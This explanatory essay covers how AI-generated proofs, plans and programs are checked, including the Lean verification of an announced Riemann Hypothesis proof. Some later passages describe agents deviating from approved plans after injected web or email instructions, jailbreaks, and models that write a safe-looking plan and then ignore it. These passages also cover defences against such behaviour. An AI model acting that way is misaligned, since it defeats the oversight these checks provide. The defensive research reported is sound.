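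nasqret (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into three stages. The theta lifts help to give an upper bound for certain sums over primes. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, those sums would eventually exceed the bound, so there is none. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs any zero to the left of 1/2 with one to the right, which rules out the left side too. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage.

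A day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), applies four criteria from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published nine days earlier. The post warned that AI-generated Lean code needs particular tests before "checked in Lean" means much.

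**The statement must be right.** A kernel can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement attached to it, which may differ from the theorem people have in mind. In the game-testing example, the model that made checking necessary also wrote the goal. Here neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write the statement, because Mathlib already contained one that experts had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it. The statement is two lines of code. For every complex number s, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The number 1 is excluded as a technicality, because the zeta function has no value there but a function in Lean has to return something for every input.

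**The code must compile.** This criterion rules out missing files, broken steps and results that only the author can reproduce. Compiling code on this scale takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* puts the compile time for the Riemann code at 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that one rebuild, on an offline machine, matched the file byte for byte.

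**The code must prove that statement.** A redefined symbol or an extra assumption could easily go unnoticed in 175,187 files, so members of the community wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly the one in the challenge. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also had Lean list every axiom the proof depends on, and it listed only the three standard ones. That rules out both hidden assumptions and skipped steps, because Lean counts a skipped step as an axiom. He also found that the Mathlib files in his build were identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered the definitions the statement relies on. Sutherland reports these results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

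**The proof must be valid.** Compiling Lean code can also run code that the author wrote, and malicious code could tamper with the check or its report. To rule this out, the checkers worked from an export, a 61.6-gigabyte data file that contains the definitions and proof terms but can't run anything. Sutherland's page gives these results for the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | What it checked | Time and hardware | Result |
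|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | All 175,187 compiled files, one by one | Finished the same day | Accepted |
| nanoda | The whole export | 28 minutes on 80 processor threads | Accepted |
| con-leche | The whole export, about 1.47 million declarations | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, about 50 GB of memory | Accepted |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 compiled files, one by one | Finished the same day | Accepted, after a higher step limit for five files |
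| Official kernel | The whole export | One thread | Still running |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron (a second verified checker) bundled with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one type of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche did support it, and the joint statement the next day lists con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the export. The statement also lists the official kernel, although according to ENTER.CO, Sutherland's run of that kernel on the export had not finished by 22 November. This discrepancy matters little, since the kernel had already accepted every file separately.

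Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. In July two of them did have such bugs at once, but one was out of date and neither had been proved correct. A false proof would now also have to get past con-leche and con-ron, which have been proved correct. Those correctness proofs assume that set theory is free of contradictions, which hardly any mathematician doubts, and they depend on whatever software checked them.

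A more ordinary weak point is how people hear about the results. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model helped write the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also used Claude Code to repeat the main checks at the University of Waterloo, finishing on 21 November. The agent only operated the checkers, and the verdicts came from programs that contain no language model. But anyone who reads the results online without rerunning the checks has to trust the agent and its supervisors too. Both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the work. Sutherland's files require no compiling, and a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory is enough.

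### What the author does not understand

Alpöge was open about how little of the argument he had mastered. In his note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he described himself as presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies the area he found hardest as higher-rank automorphic forms, the objects that the theta lifts transform. He took his description of Claude's parts from a machine-written summary and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". He wrote that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

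Checking the code could not settle every claim in the note. Alpöge had written that a full written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and several newspapers repeated the number. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he admitted the number was a joke, and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. He added that most of the material was probably unnecessary.

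On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a version of the proof that he had rewritten with colleagues and Claude. One edition has about 76,000 lines and another, meant for readers, about 300,000. The theorem statements are unchanged. Rubinstein's check of the short edition took five hours and used six kernels, all of which accepted the proof. According to ITHome, an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can compile it in an hour or two. Volunteers had tried to shrink the original by deleting unused code, but they removed only about 8%, and their version never compiled.

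The rewriting also strengthens the case that the theorem is true. If the original had passed by exploiting an undiscovered bug, the bug would have had to survive a rewriting that cut the proof to less than a hundredth of its length and replaced some of its arguments. The rewriting adds less to anyone's understanding, because Claude wrote all of the new code and its documentation, and ITHome notes that no mathematician had read it through when it came out.

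By early December mathematicians generally accepted the result. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted by ENTER.CO, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said no human understood it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which has offered a million dollars for a proof since 2000, had not decided whether to pay, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a two-year wait, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A library of Lean code may not meet the publication requirement.

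A second proof, written by a human, appeared on the day of the announcement. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked for almost twelve years on a manuscript of more than 900 pages and released it unfinished. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, found it credible and without major gaps, according to a press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He also called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people, with help from AI, soon found possible problems in Masullo's argument, so the doubts were about the proof that its author could explain.

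### Whether a certificate gives knowledge

Philosophers took up this question after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, and their proof needed a computer to work through far more cases than anyone could check by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of a proof. Mathematicians had expected to be able to survey a proof, going through it from beginning to end and being convinced, but this one had a gap that only a computer run could fill. Tymoczko argued that a computer run is a kind of experiment, so people know the theorem partly from experience, as physicists know things.

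In the Riemann proof, the computer run covers the whole argument. Proof assistants answer part of Tymoczko's worry, because a reader no longer has to trust a program written for a single problem. A proof assistant's kernel is small, people have used it on many other proofs, and anyone can check the proof with a different kernel. The run is still an experiment, but a much more reliable one.

The older kind of proof may not have been so different. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who wrote in the same year as Tymoczko's paper that mathematicians think a theorem true in the sense that formal logic could demonstrate it, though for almost all theorems "no such deduction ever took place or ever will". Mathematicians were confident in a proof because colleagues had read it and found it convincing. In the Riemann Hypothesis case, the full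 formal deduction exists but no person has read it.

Readers also make mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by one of its models, fewer than half of them with any Lean code. By mid-November three had been retracted because of a sign error, according to the Xena post, and none of those had Lean code. Three papers are too few to establish a rate, but a tired reader can easily miss a sign error that Lean's kernel would catch.

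Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, wrote *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) for Proofs and Prompts a week before Alpöge's announcement. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority and says he does not *know* a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. His model is Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice should try to picture a line that crosses it three times. The attempt fails, and the person sees why the claim is true, whereas a certificate would only confirm that it is true.

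By that standard, though, few mathematicians know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, since most who rely on it have never worked through the proof and trust the people who have. Relying on a kernel's check is also a form of trust, and the July bug aside, the kernel may well catch errors more reliably than people do. The Riemann case differs because the chain of trust does not end in a person who followed the argument and could answer questions about it.

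De Toffoli and Duede (2026) make that their central objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They point out that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so formal correctness can't be what makes them valuable. In their view, a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By this definition, Alpöge's library is not a proof. But the definition doesn't affect whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, which is the only question the four criteria were meant to answer.

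The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes a 1994 essay in which the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the test of mathematicians' work is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". The article also quotes Terence Tao on the Riemann proof: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Both remarks are about what a proof is for, and neither casts doubt on the theorem.

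How much is lost when nobody understands a proof depends on what people wanted from it. Alpöge's argument also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns a wider family of functions. Mathematicians had proved many results on the condition that this hypothesis holds, and those results are now theorems that anyone can use without understanding the 17 million lines. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, quoted by IBTimes Australia, expected that a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that are only partly linked. A kernel's acceptance of the proof doesn't help complete that dictionary until someone works out what the proof does.

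Rubinstein has started on that work with a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. In the draft of 22 November, the central inequality still rests on thirteen numbered hypotheses that the guide does not prove outright. Lean's kernel also cannot check a guide written in ordinary mathematical prose. If one of the models has misdescribed a step of the Lean proof, the theorem is still true, but the reader gets a wrong idea of why, and only someone who compares the guide with the code will notice.

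## Checking generated programs and plans

People ask language models for plans and programs far more often than for theorems, and software can check a good deal of both. Plans are easier to check because a plan is a finite list of actions that a checker can go through in full, whereas a program has to work on inputs that nobody has listed.

### Replaying a plan

A plan validator such as VAL steps through a plan one action at a time, beginning with the starting facts. It checks that each action's preconditions hold, and if they do, it removes the facts the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true. After the last action, it checks whether the resulting facts satisfy the goal.

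*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the example of a truck that has to take a package from Paris to London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload. Loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same city, and both start in Paris. Driving requires a route between the two cities, and unloading requires the package to be on the truck. If a model leaves out the loading step, the validator stops at the unloading step. If the model leaves out the unloading step, every action is possible, but the validator rejects the plan because the package is still on the truck at the end.

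For a given plan and domain file, this check is both sound and complete. The plan needs no separate certificate because it proves that the goal is reachable. The result depends on the validator, the domain file and the starting facts being correct. If the file lists a closed road as open, a plan that uses that road can pass the check and still fail when carried out.

### Finding a plan, or showing that there is none

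Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even in a simple kind of planning where every fact is either true or false. This means the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most complexity theorists believe it also includes much harder problems.

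Checking a plan takes a modest amount of time relative to the plan's length, but a plan can be enormously longer than the problem it solves. It may therefore be too long to produce or check in practice. Suppose a row of 20 switches starts with every switch off, and the goal is to have them all on. You may turn a switch on only if every switch to its right is already on, and doing so turns all of those off. The switches then count upwards in binary, so the shortest plan has 2²⁰ − 1 steps, or 1,048,575. With 60 switches, a validator that replayed a billion steps a second would need about 36 years to check the shortest plan.

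If the generator reports that there is no plan, the validator has nothing to replay. A planner's failure to find a plan is weak evidence that none exists, because the planner may have run out of time (Corrêa and colleagues gave theirs 30 minutes per task). Better evidence is a property that holds in the starting state, that every action preserves, and that rules out the goal. Suppose a package in France must reach London, but every route in the file joins two French cities. Then "the package is in a French city, or on a truck in one" is true at the start and stays true after any loading, driving or unloading, so the package never reaches London. A checker can test the property against each type of action without searching for plans. But some unsolvable planning problems probably have no short certificate like this, because if they all did, NP would equal PSPACE, which hardly anyone believes.

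### Proposing plans until one passes

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a way to use this difference in effort. They argued that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans, but were good at suggesting candidates. In their loop, a model writes a plan and VAL checks it. If a step fails, the error message goes into the next prompt and the model tries again. With up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, a standard test about restacking blocks, and 70% in a logistics domain. It solved about 10% on a version of Blocksworld with meaningless names for the actions and objects.

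Recent results contradict the claim that language models can't plan. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, gave each model the PDDL files with no tools, and counted only the plans accepted by the plan validator VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner, which had won a track of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234. The tasks were also much harder than those in earlier tests. The usual benchmark had at most 5 blocks and plans of up to 16 steps, while this one had up to 477 blocks.

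GPT-5 wrote the longest valid plan in the study, which has 1,729 steps and is from a domain about lifts. A model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each step right would have only about an 18% chance of writing a plan that long without a mistake. A person reading the plan would very likely miss a single bad step, but VAL checks step 1,700 as thoroughly as step 1.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, and GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini's reasoning traces showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle, such as Sokoban, from its structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar tasks from its training. This matters to anyone who wants to know how well the model reasons, but not to someone who only needs the plan, because a remembered plan is checked in the same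 way as a new one.

Conventional planners still need far less computing power, since they run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds. They are also better in some domains. In the lift domain, all three conventional planners solved all 45 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36, but in a domain about making sandwiches, Gemini solved 44 and the best planner solved 31. A user can run both and take whichever plan passes the check.

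### Who carries out the plan

In another arrangement, the model writes the formal problem and a planner finds the plan, as in the game-testing example. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have models write the domain file as well, refine both files in several steps, and translate the finished plan back into English. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* allows the model up to five rounds of repair using errors from a validator and a planner. These errors show whether the files are well formed and whether the problem has a solution but, as before, not whether the model misread the request.

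A validator's verdict on a plan applies to what happens only if the plan is executed as written. If ordinary software reads the plan and sends exactly those actions, in order, to the game or the warehouse, the language model has no further influence, and the verdict holds as far as the domain file is accurate.

When the model that wrote a plan also carries it out, validating the plan's text does not ensure that the model will follow it. An agent may write a good plan, get it approved, and then do something else at step 3, perhaps because a web page it read contained new instructions.

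In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) study models that write a short hidden plan before each answer. The plan labels the request as harmless, as a jailbreak (an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules) or as an attempt to extract secrets, and sets out whether the model will answer, refuse or deflect. They point out that a model can write a plausible plan and ignore it. So they trained the models with a reward that was high only when a correct plan came with a safe answer, and that gave the largest penalty to a correct plan followed by an unsafe answer. Jailbreaks against a small model succeeded 11.6% of the time with this reward, compared with 24.0% with a reward that scored the plan and the answer separately.

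That is a real improvement, but this kind of training offers no guarantee. Jampani and colleagues also describe an optional wrapper, an ordinary program that compares the answer with the plan and substitutes a refusal if the model committed to refusing but then partly complied. The wrapper compares only the kind of response, which is much less than VAL checks, but the model can't get around the comparison as long as the program recognises compliance.

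### Programs that come with a proof

In 1997, George Necula described proof-carrying code, a general method for checking a program from an untrusted author. The recipient publishes a safety policy. The author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

Suppose a policy allows a program to read only slots 0 to n − 1 of a table, and the program reads slot i, where i is never negative, after testing that i is less than n. The recipient's software works out from the program's text what must be true for the policy to hold. Here, the statement to prove is that for all i and n, if i is at least 0 and less than n, then slot i is permitted. The proof is trivial. Without the test, the statement would be that every nonnegative i is less than every n, which is false, so it has no proof.

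The recipient should derive the statement to be proved, because a dishonest author would otherwise prove something easier. As with certifying programs, tampering does no harm, because an altered program that still passes the check is also safe. The guarantee holds for all inputs but covers only the policy, so the program above will never read outside the table but may still read the wrong slot.

The use of Necula's method was long limited because somebody had to write the proofs, but a language model can now do some of that work. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published *A benchmark for vericoding*, which tested whether off-the-shelf models could write code from a formal specification and prove that the code met it. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds many proof steps by itself, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the programming language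 Rust, and 27% in Lean. A sound checker rejects the failed attempts, so they waste only time. These figures are more than a year old and are probably far too low for current models, given what models have since done in Lean. In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) mention that a model has generated distributed protocols, the rules by which networked computers coordinate, along with machine-checked proofs.

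The same idea can apply to single actions, which helps with agents that depart from their plans. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to attach a Lean proof to every tool call, showing that the call respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out the statement the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and only then makes the call. In the paper's example, an agent arranging a family's trip may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission, the hotel has no qualifying rating on record, so the statement is false and no proof gets through. An injected email that asks for the passport fails in the same way.

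The Airlock does not detect the commission or the injection. Ciliberto and colleagues prove in Lean that the contract's constraints hold for every agent, including malicious ones, provided that the proof checker and the Airlock's software are correct and the tool descriptions match the real world. The agent can change its plan any number of times because it proves one step at a time.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a cryptographic version, in which the recipient need not see the data behind an action. The method turns a policy into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. If an agent has to pay exactly 900 euros to supplier 1 or supplier 2, the policy for a payment p to supplier r is

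(p − 900)² + (r − 1)²(r − 2)² = 0

Paying 900 to supplier 2 gives a total of 0, while paying 900 to supplier 3 gives 4. A short cryptographic proof can show that the total is 0 without revealing p or r. Such proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions and have a tiny chance of passing a false claim.

### 174 controllers for a steel mill

If a solver can find a proof, nobody has to write one. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) tries this approach on controllers for hot steel rolling, in which a mill presses a heated slab thinner over several passes. Before each pass, a controller chooses how much thickness to take off, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Siboni and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write controllers as short Python functions and improve them with feedback from a simulator. The best one scored about a third higher than a simple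 handwritten controller. They then audited 174 of the generated controllers against 11 properties.

The audit translates a controller into formulas for Z3, a solver that extends SAT solving to numbers, and uses Z3 to search for an input that breaks the property. As with SAT, anyone can confirm a counterexample. If Z3 reports that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated ranges. To test whether a controller slows down as the force on the rolls rises, the audit compares two copies of it with identical inputs except for the force, and searches for a case where the copy with the higher force sets the higher speed.

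Z3 can follow only code that the audit knows how to translate. Wherever the translation failed, the audit ran the controller on 207 test inputs instead. These are the results for seven of the properties:

| Property | Proved for all inputs in range | Counterexample found | Left to tests | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rolls below the target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the mill's limit per pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
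| Never asks for a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits longer when the steel's crystal grains are smaller | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Rolls more slowly when the force is higher | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Takes more off a thicker slab | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Changes speed with force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

The three perfect rows are less impressive than they look. The simulator gives each controller a list of permitted reductions, which excludes any that would overshoot the target or exceed the limit, and it blocks all other choices. Z3 proved the safety properties by showing that every permitted reduction satisfies them, so the proof appears to depend on the list and the software that enforces it, and hardly at all on what Gemini wrote. This is still a sound way to make a mill safe, and perhaps better than relying on 174 separate programs.

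The tests were much weaker than the proofs. The best controller passed every test, yet it breaks the rule about thicker slabs. With a target of 5 mm, it takes 2.0 mm off a slab of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm off a slab of 7.05 mm. None of the 207 test inputs showed this.

The audit tool also had bugs. When the translator met code that it couldn't handle, an early version sometimes kept an old value for a variable. The tool was then checking a controller that never took anything off the slab, and it "proved" the rule about thicker slabs for 63 controllers, including the best one. Another check compared a formula with itself and so succeeded for all 174. Siboni and colleagues found and fixed these errors when they ran the audit on the whole set. Z3 was not at fault, since its results were correct for the formulas it received. The translator is part of the trusted base, just as the solver is, and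 running it on generated code in an unexpected style is a good way to find its bugs.

No property required a controller to finish the job. When the best controller had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm, it reached 5.400015 mm. That left 3.400015 mm to remove, slightly more than the next pass's limit of 3.4 mm, so the code skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of only 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness didn't change, and the controller repeated the request until it ran out of passes. It stalled like this on 5 of 42 jobs outside its training range, without breaking any safety property.

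### Comparing a new program with an old one

Most software has no formal specification, but there may be an older program that does the same job. Differential testing runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and reports any difference in their outputs. The old program serves as the specification, so its bugs count as correct behaviour. Passing the test guarantees only that the two programs agree on the inputs tried.

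The largest recent example of replacing a program like this is Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May, mostly as a mechanical, file-by-file port. At the peak, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

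The method Sumner describes is closely related to differential testing. Bun's test suite of about a million checks is written in TypeScript, so it could run on the Rust version as it had on the Zig version. The tests' expected results took the place of the old program's output. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and on 14 May the tests passed on all six platforms. Earlier in the port, Claude had replaced functions that would not compile with empty stubs. Stubs compile, but a test that needs the missing function will usually fail.

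Sumner chose Rust because a large share of Bun's bugs involved memory, such as using a block of memory after the program had freed it. In ordinary Rust, the compiler rejects programs that do this, so the port ruled out, for every input, some errors that testing could have missed. But the compiler's guarantee doesn't cover code marked "unsafe", and a line-by-line port needs quite a lot of it. In one case, Claude's code passed a block of memory to a library written in C and then freed it while the library was still using it. The code compiled, but another copy of Claude, instructed to assume that the code was wrong, caught the mistake before the team merged the code.

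Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model. He writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since June, that it starts 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than any public release, which supports the first claim. Weeks of heavy use without much complaint are decent evidence that the port behaves like the original in ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence that it does so on rare inputs.

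Researchers can also compare programs by counting failures, which takes less work than matching outputs. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten standard Linux utilities from their documentation. They then ran the same fuzz tests on the new and the human-written versions, feeding each program large numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes and hangs. The generated programs were usually as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more reliable. They had fewer memory errors but more hangs, such as loops that never end.

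Fuzzing needs no specification because a crash is wrong whatever the program is for. Without a specification, it can't detect a wrong answer, so a program that promptly prints one will pass. Generated programs fail in different ways from human-written ones, so testing habits built around human programmers' mistakes may miss some of their errors.

### Checking what a program does as it runs

Sometimes none of these methods is enough, because the code is too complicated to prove correct, a test may miss a deliberately hidden fault, and an error cannot be undone. Hu and colleagues consider a model that rewrites a device driver, the code an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware, for each machine. A driver that writes to the wrong part of a disk destroys data, and the model that wrote it may be compromised.

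They argue that a proof is fragile here because it applies to only one version of the driver, so every rewrite needs a new proof. It also assumes that the hardware model is accurate, the compiler is correct, and the program on the machine is the one the proof describes. If any of these assumptions is false, the proof fails without warning.

Their alternative is to let the generated driver only propose commands. A small, hand-written program, the mediator, holds the original request and the specification, and only it can send commands to the device. Suppose the operating system requests a write to blocks 100 to 107 and the driver proposes a write starting at block 200. Block 200 exists and the data comes from the right place, so a check only for whether the command is permitted would let it through. The mediator compares 200 with the 100 in the request and rejects the command before anything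 reaches the disk. The driver chooses only which free slot in the device's queue to use, and the mediator checks that too.

The guarantee is that the specification allows every sequence of commands that reaches the device. This holds even if the driver is rewritten, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the driver. It doesn't ensure that the driver will do anything, since a hostile or broken driver may never propose a command. It also doesn't cover errors in the specification or information leaked through timing.

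The approach works only where the mediator can determine a command's purpose from the command itself. A disk command names its operation, its blocks and its source, so the mediator can check each command on its own. Hu and colleagues contrast this with mediating a file system at the level of single disk blocks, where the same write might be part of creating, deleting or renaming a folder, or of corrupting the disk. To distinguish these cases, the mediator would have to reconstruct most of the file system, which would make it about as complicated as the code it was supposed to check.

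They list six conditions. The commands must be readable, and the mediator must see every input the specification mentions and be able to group commands by request. Nothing may bypass the mediator, the possible outcomes of a command must form a known list, and saving data permanently must require an explicit command. This is a position paper with no implementation or measurements, so nobody yet knows how much the mediator would slow a driver down.

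## Whether the specification says what was meant

A kernel, plan validator or mediator enforces whatever specification it is given. If the checker is sound, people no longer have to trust the proof, plan or driver, but they still have to trust the specification, because the checker won't catch a mistake in it.

### A false statement that compiles

The Xena post shows how small such a mistake can be, with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The code gives the name `FermatsLastTheorem` to a claim about every a, b, c and n of type ℕ:

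`n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. The code still compiles because it defines the statement without claiming to prove it. Lean checks that the line makes sense, for instance that there is a number on each side of the ≠ sign. It has to accept false statements too, or nobody could write down a conjecture before settling it.

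No proof of this version can pass the kernel, so asking a model for one would only waste computing time. Asking the model to prove or disprove it is riskier, because the model could return a = b = c = 0, which is a valid disproof of a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

A statement that is too weak does more harm. Suppose someone excludes 0 but types a where b should be, so the formula becomes aⁿ + aⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is true and fairly easy to prove, since it could fail only if (c/a)ⁿ were 2, and no fraction has an nth power of 2. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, and the theorem would still be called `FermatsLastTheorem`.

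Lean code accompanies 290 of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of these does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and the post's author suspects that the company released some formalisations before they were complete.

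*Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (Cârstea and Oksanen, 2026) describes a related case. The Calderón problem asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of a body determine how well each point inside it conducts. One of OpenAI's papers announces that they do for smooth materials, even ones that conduct better in some directions than others, except for distortions of the interior that no surface measurement can detect. OpenAI's published Lean code for this group of results proves that the measurements do not determine the interior for materials that conduct equally in all directions but whose conductivity can vary very irregularly from point to point. Both results can be true, but the code doesn't support the paper's theorem.

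### Statements that rest on generated definitions

An expert can read the Fermat statement in seconds because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Other statements need far more reading, such as the classification of the finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, roughly as the primes are the building blocks of the whole numbers. The theorem sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of it.

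According to the Xena post, the file with Axiom's statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including the sporadic groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib.

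The author thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If one definition mistakenly described some other group in place of a sporadic one, the real sporadic group would be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and would have no proof. But this reasoning only rules out mistakes that leave a group off the list. If one definition were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial to prove.

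### The Navier–Stokes formalisation

A formal proof often comes with a proof in ordinary prose, and the two may not match. In September 2026 OpenAI released both kinds of proof for a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The official prize problem asks whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, such as a point where its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI claims to have settled the problem by proving the problem's statement C, which allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

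*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the paper with the Lean code. It begins with a much smaller claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and argues that neither factor can be negative. The factorisation is wrong, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The theorem is true and Lean accepted the proof, but the prose argument is still wrong.

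This can happen whenever a model uses the prose as a guide and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of a fixed statement. That test doesn't compare the reasoning in the two versions, so a model that runs into an error in the prose can pass by working around it.

Bastounis and colleagues give two examples of differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. Lemma 8.6 of the OpenAI paper concerns an equation whose solution depends on a given function. Controlling the first m derivatives of the solution requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the given function in the paper, but m + 5 in the Lean code. The Lean version is therefore weaker. It requires the extra derivative because its proof uses a cruder estimate. The other example is a bound on an effect of the fluid's pressure, where the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method.

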